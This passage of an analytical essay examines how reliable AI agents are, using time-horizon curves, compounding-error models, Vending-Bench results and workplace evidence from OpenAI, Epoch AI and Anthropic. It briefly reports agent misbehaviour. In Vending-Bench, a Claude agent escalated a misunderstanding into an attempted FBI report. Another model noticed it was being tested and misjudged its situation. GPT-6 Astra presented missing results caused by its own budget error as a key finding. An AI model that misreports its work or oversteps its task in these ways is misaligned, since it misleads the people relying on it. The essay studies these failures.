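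Witkin replies that the errors may not be uniform. Real specialists might save far more time on the long tasks than on the short ones, which would compress the range of task lengths and slow the apparent growth. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could cause a similar bias, and asked METR for the data to test this. Other errors understate AI horizons. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its timings, and including them raises the horizons by 28–47%.

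The chart is still useful as a record of progress despite these criticisms, because the doubling time has held up under most challenges. The criticisms matter more for the headcount argument. A forecaster can tolerate task lengths that are all wrong by the same factor, since the doubling time stays the same, but estimating what a copy is worth today requires knowing how long a task it can finish now, and the evidence for that is weaker.

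### Failing at the same tasks, or at random

An agent with a 50% success rate might always succeed at half the tasks and always fail at the rest, or it might have an even chance at each one. An employer could learn which tasks to give the first kind of agent, but couldn't predict whether the second kind would succeed at any particular task.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run an agent several times on each task, calculate its success rate p on that task, and average (2p − 1)² over all the tasks to get a consistency score. An agent that gets the same result every time it repeats a task scores 1, even if it always fails. One with a 50% chance of success on every task scores 0, given enough runs. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores only 0.64, despite its excellent accuracy.

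The tests covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. They used two benchmarks, one made up of research problems for a general assistant and the other simulating customer service for an airline. All the models had low consistency, and smaller ones were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The overall reliability score, which also covers how well agents cope with changed conditions and judge their own chances of success, improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and barely any on the research problems. Most agents coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded.

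On average, agents' stated confidence has moved closer to how often they are right. But on the research problems, they have not become noticeably better at telling which of their answers are wrong, and a manager who wanted to check only the doubtful answers would need them to do that. These results come from two benchmarks, each run with a single software setup, and newer models have come out since the study, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

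METR's data look more consistent. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, it got the same result every time in 83% of cases, whereas independent draws from the standard curve would have given about 60%. This is probably because METR's tasks vary so widely in difficulty that most are either easy or hopeless for a given model. On tasks near its horizon, which take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and varied on the rest, according to METR. Having more copies of GPT-5 attempt the same task would help only where its results varied.

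### What a horizon says about a copy's value

An 80% horizon of one hour means that the agent should succeed four times in five at self-contained, clearly specified tasks, mostly in software, that would take a capable newcomer an hour. Calculating q also requires knowing how fast the agent works and how much harm its failures do. The table assumes that GPT-5 works four times as fast as a person, whether or not it succeeds, and gives its value per copy in two cases. In the first, failures only waste time. In the second, each failure destroys as much value as a success creates, as might happen if an agent damaged a customer's database.

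| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success | q if failures only waste time | q if a failure cancels a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 27% | 1.1 | −1.9 |
| 40 hours | 9% | 0.4 | −3.3 |

The speed is an assumption and GPT-5 is an old model, but a longer horizon would shift the rows without changing the pattern. A copy can be worth several people on short tasks and have negative value on long ones. Its value at the 50% horizon depends entirely on what happens to the bad results. The first case also assumes that somebody can recognize a failure without any work, which is roughly true for a program that must pass a test but clearly not for a research plan.

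Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. What METR means by a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. A million copies with a one-hour horizon could therefore clear an enormous backlog of one-hour jobs in an afternoon and still be unable to finish a project that would take one engineer a month.

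## Working out how errors build up over a long job

An engineer's month-long project consists of many smaller steps, and an agent that is good at each of them can still be bad at the whole. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and nobody repairs them. It then finishes a job of n steps with probability

P = pⁿ

At 99% per step, the 37% chance of getting through a hundred steps shrinks to about 0.004% for a thousand. This looks damning for agents, but the same formula also predicts fast progress. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange it to give the longest job that an agent can finish at a success rate of s:

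n = ln s ÷ ln p

If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the job, an AI has a 50% chance of completing a job of 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 steps at 99.9% and 6,931 steps at 99.99%. Going from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it allows jobs ten times as long at the same success rate.

### A half-life for agents

Real jobs don't divide neatly into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaces steps with time, which he measures as METR does, by how long the work would take a person. He supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the job. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element:

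S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

T is the agent's half-life, which is the same thing as its 50% time horizon. Taking logarithms gives the longest job it can do at any other success rate:

t = T × ln s ÷ ln 0.5

The table applies this to a 12-hour horizon, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column shows the delay between the 50% horizon reaching a given length and the stricter horizon reaching it, if horizons double every four months.

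| Success rate required | Longest job | With a 12-hour half-life | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | T/3.1 | 3 hours 52 minutes | 7 months |
| 99% | T/69 | 10 minutes | 2 years |
| 99.9% | T/693 | 1 minute | just over 3 years |

Ord uses the model to explain why an agent that can do one day's work may not manage two in a row. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For jobs that must not fail, the agent's half-life has to be far longer than the job. To have a 99% chance of finishing a week-long job, an agent needs a half-life of 69 working weeks, and for a 99.9% chance it needs more than 13 years.

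### Whether the risk stays constant

The half-life model fits METR's data only roughly, because the measured gap between 50% and 80% horizons is wider than the factor of three it predicts. The predicted 80% horizon for GPT-5 is 44 minutes, but METR measured 25.

In February 2026 Ord gave up the hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, the next simplest model of failure over time. One can write it as

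S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k is 1, the risk of failure per minute is constant, as in the half-life model, and when k is below 1, the risk falls as the job goes on. Hamilton found k values of about 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for people, so the half-life model fits people worse than it fits AI. The table compares success rates for workers who all have the same 50% horizon.

| Length of job | Constant risk (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
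|---|---|---|---|
| T/10 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4T | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10T | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The data Ord used in 2025 already showed people's advantage on long jobs. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. If their risk of failure had stayed constant throughout a task, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but by his own rule, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, and 12 hours is three doublings of an hour and a half.) He suggests that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. He also raises the possibility that the human curve pools people of different ability, which would flatten it even if each person's risk were constant.

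Hamilton's result is more encouraging for long jobs than for jobs that must not fail. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon of an agent with a 12-hour half-life drops from ten minutes to 37 seconds. But that is far outside the range of good data. The same curve implies that METR's human testers would have a 99% horizon of only about 0.06 seconds, which is absurd. METR's own logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and, according to Ord, gives 99% horizons 20 times as long. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

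These curves also don't necessarily show how an agent's risk of failing changes during a job. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its overall chance of failing is 28% in the first hour and 7% in the eleventh, even though its hourly risk on each task stays constant, because nearly all the tasks it hasn't failed by then are ones with the ten-hour half-life. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that if an agent's results follow METR's curve and its 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, the risk within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

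Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these cases, because they show how much of the curve comes from some tasks being harder than others. When Zhao re-analyzed METR's repeated runs, he found no evidence that the risk of failure falls during a task, and signs that it rises for several leading models. The second finding depends on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one.

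Zhao tested this on chains of simple arithmetic, where each result feeds into the next calculation. He gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 chains and ran each one eight times at each of two lengths. When the chain ended at step 24, the model got every step right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same chain continued to step 48, it got the first 24 steps right in only 573. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain was 96 steps long. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the drop in the first model and about half in the second. These are small models and the task involves no tools, but the result is a reason for caution about the product formula, because p itself may fall as n rises.

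### Mistakes that agents repair and mistakes that multiply

The product formula treats every mistake as fatal, which is its least realistic assumption. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes, its chance of success becomes

P = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

If p is 99% and the job has a hundred steps, repairing nine in ten mistakes raises the success rate from 37% to 90%, and repairing 99 in a hundred raises it to 99%. If each repair takes ten extra steps, the job takes only about a tenth longer. An agent that is poor at avoiding mistakes but good at finding them can therefore still be useful.

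Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer agents adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat the action that had failed. The newer agents still had trouble in settings without clear feedback, as one would expect, since an agent can't fix a mistake it can't detect.

Agents can also get worse after a mistake. To study this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all of the seven open models they tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% success rate within 15 turns.

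Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so a small constant error rate could not explain the failures. Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the models' earlier answers, inserting mistakes at a rate they chose, and measured accuracy on turn 100. The more mistakes the earlier answers contained, the more new ones the models made, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Larger models had less trouble with long inputs, which is a separate problem, but they still showed self-conditioning.

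Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering kept the same accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing the old answers from the record also helped models that did not reason. Telling those models to check their work was not a complete fix.

The researchers also measured how many additions reasoning models could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the product formula, GPT-5's score corresponds to 99.99% accuracy per step and Claude's to 99.95%. That difference of 0.04 percentage points, which few ordinary tests could detect, made the longest feasible job about five times as long.

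A running sum is far simpler than an office job, and Sinha and colleagues say that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also read other researchers' notes on failed runs in more realistic tests, and judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of problems for a general assistant), 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household chores. Those percentages depend on how they interpreted the notes, and the agents tested predate the current generation.

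### Whether long jobs fail at random

An agent may fail a long job because it consistently pursues the wrong goal or uses the wrong method, or because it does something different each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, which is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the answers scatter:

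error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's error that is due to variance. A model that always picks the same wrong option scores 0, and one whose errors are due entirely to variance scores 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. In every case, errors were more random on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were considerably more random.

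Larger models were not always more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became less random as models grew. Errors on the hardest questions stayed as random or became more random, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

This supports the compounding objection less than it seems to, because incoherence is the proportion of error that is random, not the amount. If a model's total error falls from 40 to 10 while the random share rises from 50% to 80%, random error still falls from 20 to 8. Another attempt might also avoid a random failure. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. But they point out that this is impractical for an agent acting in the world,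 which usually can't return to the start and try again.

### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending-machine business to test whether an agent stays reliable over months, which short puzzles cannot show. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Each task is easy, but a run can take 2,000 messages and about 25 million tokens.

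In the first results, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. One person who tried the task for five hours reached $844. But in its worst run Claude sold nothing and ended with $476, and every model had runs in which its performance broke down.

Many of the collapses started with the same small misunderstanding. On the morning of a delivery date, the agent would assume the order had already arrived, when it was due later that day, and its attempt to restock the machine would fail. A person would have waited a few hours, but in Claude's worst run the agent declared the business closed, noticed the $2 fee was still leaving its account and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Recoveries were rare, although one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent, after hundreds of despairing messages, reread a delivery email and went back to selling.

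This pattern looks like self-conditioning, in which a wrong belief enters the record and later messages build on it, though the experiment did not test this explanation directly. A full memory explains the pattern less well, because Claude's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and in a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger memories did worse.

Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since replaced it with a harder version that lasts a full simulated year and counts only the money in the bank. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard on the *Vending-Bench 2* page with an average of $15,515, plus or minus $1,074, over five runs. The scores are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones, but a margin that narrow rules out a collapse like Claude's. For the best models, staying coherent through a simulated year no longer seems to be the main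 difficulty.

Progress is not uniform, though. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the $11,182 of the older Opus 5. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came only 12th in November. It had recognized that it was being tested, mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. A formula for how small errors accumulate does not describe poor judgment that lasts a whole year.

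Results with real money are worse, but they are weak evidence about long jobs because they cover only the first three days or so of each business, when few human founders would be in profit either. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real online businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours, and that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

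### When compounding is a strong objection

How much compounding lowers q depends mostly on how soon somebody can catch a mistake. Take a job of a thousand steps at 99% accuracy per step, and suppose that checks are perfect and take no work. If the only check comes at the end and a failed job has to start again from the beginning, an agent will need about 23,000 attempts on average to succeed once, which divides q by about 23,000. If there is a check after every ten steps and the agent redoes only the blocks that fail, it gets through each block about 90% of the time and does about 11% more work than if it never made mistakes, which divides q by about 1.1.

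Zhao's arithmetic chains show a similar effect. When he gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, its error rate fell back to about that of a short chain. This required someone to know that the result of step 24 was correct, and in real work such checks take effort and can miss errors. Much software work still comes fairly close to these conditions, because programmers can run tests after every change and undo the bad ones.

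Compounding errors are a much stronger objection for jobs in which mistakes stay hidden until the end or can't be undone. A research program may rest for months on a faulty measurement, and nobody can take back a payment to a fraudster or a message that gives away a secret. Extra copies are of limited use in such jobs because a second copy has to start from the situation the first one left.

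## Checking the numbers against real workplaces

Benchmarks give agents jobs designed as tests. In the second half of 2026, several organizations also published records of how agents did on their own staff's work. Most of these organizations build or evaluate AI, so their staff know the tools well and much of their work is software. If agents do badly there, they are unlikely to do better in an average office.

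### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) counts every eight hours of agent running time as a workday. By mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Until June the ratio had been below one. OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

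A second report under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of November 18, covers how often agents succeed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents needed no human intervention to complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

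The averages don't show how much results varied between kinds of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running and serving finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported the second figure as a 75% failure rate, which is too harsh because the other 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in.

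Researchers often step in to help agents. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, a 35% unaided success rate would imply that agents completed more than 70% of such tasks when they had help. This is only a rough inference, because OpenAI changed its methods between the two reports, but it suggests that brief, well-timed help from a person can double the share of these tasks that agents complete.

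For the September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judged from the available records, rather than a person, whether each of these tasks had succeeded. The bands are also based on estimates of how long a person would have needed, not on measured times. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those were mostly open-ended tasks with no clear result, the published success rates are too high for research work as a whole.

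### Why 3.1 agent-workdays are not 3.1 workers

The ratio counts hours of running time, although, as Jungco (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, it may sound like three additional researchers for every human one. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours fixing an important bug. Token counts have the same weakness. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but nobody thinks they became 50 times as productive.

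In principle, the true number of workers could be higher than 3.1, because agents are fast. If they worked four times as fast as people, the speed assumed for GPT-5 in the earlier table, and 46% of their work succeeded, 3.1 agent-workdays would be worth 5.7 human workdays. This assumes that failures cause no harm or extra work, that people spend no time giving instructions or checking results, and that every task was worth a researcher's time.

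A different estimate comes from a survey in the November report, in which the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents, according to EconoTimes. That means six people with agents are about as good as ten without. At the August ratio, the six would run about 19 agent-workdays a day in place of four colleagues, so each agent-workday would be worth roughly 0.2 of a human workday.

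This is a guess based on a hypothetical question, and people may overstate the value of colleagues they don't have to lose. The ratio has probably also risen since August. The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, though part of the increase may come from more expensive models. A higher ratio would make each agent-workday worth less than 0.2.

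Even so, the estimate is far below the 1 or more that Karnofsky's premise requires, and it applies to agents directed by people. Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning, even now. The agents have replaced human help more fully in the narrower area of troubleshooting the company's research systems. Several teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

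### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI tested models more directly, on its own employees' jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described the first round in October. The tasks fell into five categories and included designing graphics, planning research projects, coding and analyzing data. Models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Epoch graded the results against a list of what it expects from a human employee, with 100% meaning that it could safely hand the task over.

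Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it. They also doubt that a 65% score means the models are two-thirds of the way to automating the work, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones.

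The models did better on clearly defined work than on work that called for judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

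In November, Epoch repeated the test with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index of many benchmarks. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard.

Epoch's choice of tasks makes that result a little less striking. It had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the test will always consist of tasks that models fail. The test is therefore good evidence that models can't do important parts of these jobs, but it can't show what share of the jobs those parts make up.

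The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, with 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. In its first results, from 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, according to a reader's summary below the post by Hong and colleagues. Work below professional quality accounted for 45.6% of the failures, and incomplete or malformed files for 35.7%. GPT-5 scored 57% on the ten-ability average of Hendrycks and colleagues, so that average was a very poor guide to how much paid work it could finish.

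MIT FutureTech's statement that AI was failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects suggests that little had changed by April 2026. But those results predate the models Epoch tested, and the best agents may do considerably better now.

The Remote Labor Index's 2.5% success rate and Epoch's 65% score are also closer than they look, because the Remote Labor Index counts only finished projects, while Epoch gives credit for each requirement. An agent that met each of ten independent requirements 65% of the time would meet all ten on only about 1% of projects. The all-or-nothing count is the one that matters for an organization with no people to repair the work.

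### Evidence of a faster laboratory

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic, where METR's staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 looking for signs that AI was speeding up research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

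The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic had understated its earlier scores or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

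*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the assessment's finding that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively credits about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from competitors. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but it says that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together.

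Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite and called it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

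A doubling of progress at Anthropic is a large effect, given that agents at a rival company complete fewer than half of their longer tasks without help. The findings are compatible because people at Anthropic can give agents the work they do well and fix the rest. The doubling is therefore evidence for a high comparative-advantage count, in which people fill the gaps, but much weaker evidence about what copies could do alone. Doubling the speed of research also doesn't necessarily equal doubling the staff, because the relation between them depends on which steps hold research back.

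### Comparing two models when nobody will work without one

Giving some researchers AI and others none would be a simpler way to measure its effect. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who took about 20% longer when they used AI tools. It started a larger trial that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new data became unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those who refused probably gained the most from it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

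METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, gets around the refusals by giving everyone an AI model. Researchers randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

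That is a large gain from changing the model alone, in a setting that involved people. But the task has a single number to improve, which anyone can measure by running the program. The pilot also does not show how either group compares with people working alone, so it gives the change in q between the two models but not the value of q for either one.

### Naam's thirty-threefold gap

Ramez Naam compared the workplace records with METR's chart and concluded that the chart is badly misleading. He finds that, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons for the models in question are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. He also gives a ratio of more than 100, which compares the same internal data with the best model on the extrapolated chart.

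The first input to check is OpenAI's internal horizon. Naam's ratios imply that he puts it at about 12 minutes, which is surprisingly short for agents that finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. Fitting METR's logistic curve to the two success rates for each month would test this estimate, with the midpoint of each band on a logarithmic scale as the typical task length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
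|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

So Naam's figure is about right, given the published rates. The table also supports his claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecast. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to the four-month doubling time in METR's chart.

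The 80% figures are fragile, though, because they come from extending the curve far beyond the data. If agents had completed 49% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, the implied 80% horizon would be 31 minutes, almost twice as long.

His other input is weaker, because the long horizons are converted from Epoch AI's index rather than measured by METR. If Naam used the same 12 minutes throughout, a ratio of 33 corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours. METR's 80% horizons have typically been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so the matching 50% horizon would be 26 to 40 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

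Naam answers three objections in an addendum. One is that Epoch's index may not be the ideal measure, which is the problem just described. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he used. He complains that Anthropic has not published comparable records, so nobody outside the company can rule this out. But there was no sign of such a lead in Epoch's November test, where Fable 5.2 fell short of the employee standard along with the rest.

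The third objection is that some of the tasks people give agents are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong, whereas METR's tasks generally have a solution. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Removing those tasks from the October figures would raise the implied 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes and reduce the gap from 33-fold to about 12-fold, which is still large. The one-fifth share is only an assumption.

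### Where the rest of the gap comes from

Part of the gap may arise because the two sets of estimates are based on different people's working times. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own engineers on problems from METR's code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's systems, they would list the same task as far shorter than METR's chart would. Dividing 33 by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of about two to seven times, and allowing for impossible tasks could close most of that. The agents would then be about as good as the chart implies, but an employer who wanted to replace experienced staff would have to use the shorter horizon.

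Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks. Benchmarks need tasks that software can grade, and Naam argues that this selects for clear-cut problems, even within computer science. The gap between 79% and 25% inside OpenAI shows how much the choice of task matters, since the employer, staff and tools were the same.

Agents at a company often lack context that everybody around them has. In most offices, the reason for a strange piece of code may be in a private message or in somebody's head. METR deliberately avoided this problem when it tested agents on real open-source software. METR's *Research Update* (2025) explains that the projects were well documented and that their developers discussed everything in public, so an agent could find what it needed. METR also set up the software for each task in advance.

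Workplaces also apply stricter standards. A program can pass every automatic test and still be poorly documented, which METR cites as a flaw that tests can't easily judge. Epoch's graders would have noticed it, as would a researcher who had to maintain the code a month later. Some flaws, such as a cluttered chart, might not matter to copies working for themselves, but a wrong experimental result caused by a token budget would.

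Finally, the mix of tasks changes as people learn what agents can do. Johnston and colleagues studied individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that the share who had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If people hand over harder work as agents improve, success rates will understate the improvement, even among tasks in the same length band. Success rates can also overstate it, because people learn which requests are hopeless and stop making them. OpenAI warns that, for this reason, its March and October figures do not isolate changes in ability.

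The tasks that nobody delegates matter most to the headcount argument. OpenAI's researchers still set priorities, decide which results to pursue and judge when to scale up or stop, so the success rates cover little of that work. An organization made up only of copies would have to do that work too.

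## Raising reliability with repeated attempts, votes and checks

In October, OpenAI's agents finished only 46% of longer tasks without help, a rate most employers would not accept from an employee. But someone with millions of copies can put several on the same task and keep the best answer. This improves reliability but leaves fewer copies for other work. The number of copies needed depends mostly on how they identify the best answer.

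### Trying again until something works

Suppose that a copy succeeds with probability p, that attempts are independent, and that a perfect verifier recognizes a success as soon as it appears. (A verifier is any check that accepts or rejects a piece of work.) The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.3 of succeeding, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success and ten give 97%. If the copies stop at the first success, they need 1/p attempts on average, or about 3.3. A copy that succeeds 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average, which may still be practical.

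*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made this approach popular by letting models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems in open-source software, DeepSeek's coding model solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Repetition could also save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the set for about $11, while one attempt each with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. Current models do far better on a first attempt, but repeating attempts still raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

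Applying the formula to an average success rate gives results that are much too optimistic. On a sample of 128 competition-style mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, had an average success rate of 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Iyengar (2026) calculated in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the true figure is 61%. It is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that, in general, each problem follows the formula, but a tail of very hard problems makes the average success rate rise more slowly with repeated attempts.

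That tail also accounts for most of the attempts. Suppose a copy has a 50% chance of success per attempt on half its tasks and a 1% chance on the rest, an average of 25.5%. Dividing 1 by that average gives about four attempts per task, but the easy tasks take two on average and the hard ones 100, so the true average is 51.

### Letting the copies vote

If there is no verifier, the copies can vote. Suppose five copies independently answer a question with two possible answers, and each is right 70% of the time. All five are right 17% of the time, exactly four 36% and exactly three 31%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. If each copy is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single copy. Adding more voters pushes the majority's accuracy toward 100% in the first case and toward zero in the second.

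The margin matters more than the number of voters. If one answer leads by d votes, it is right with probability

1 ÷ [1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^d]

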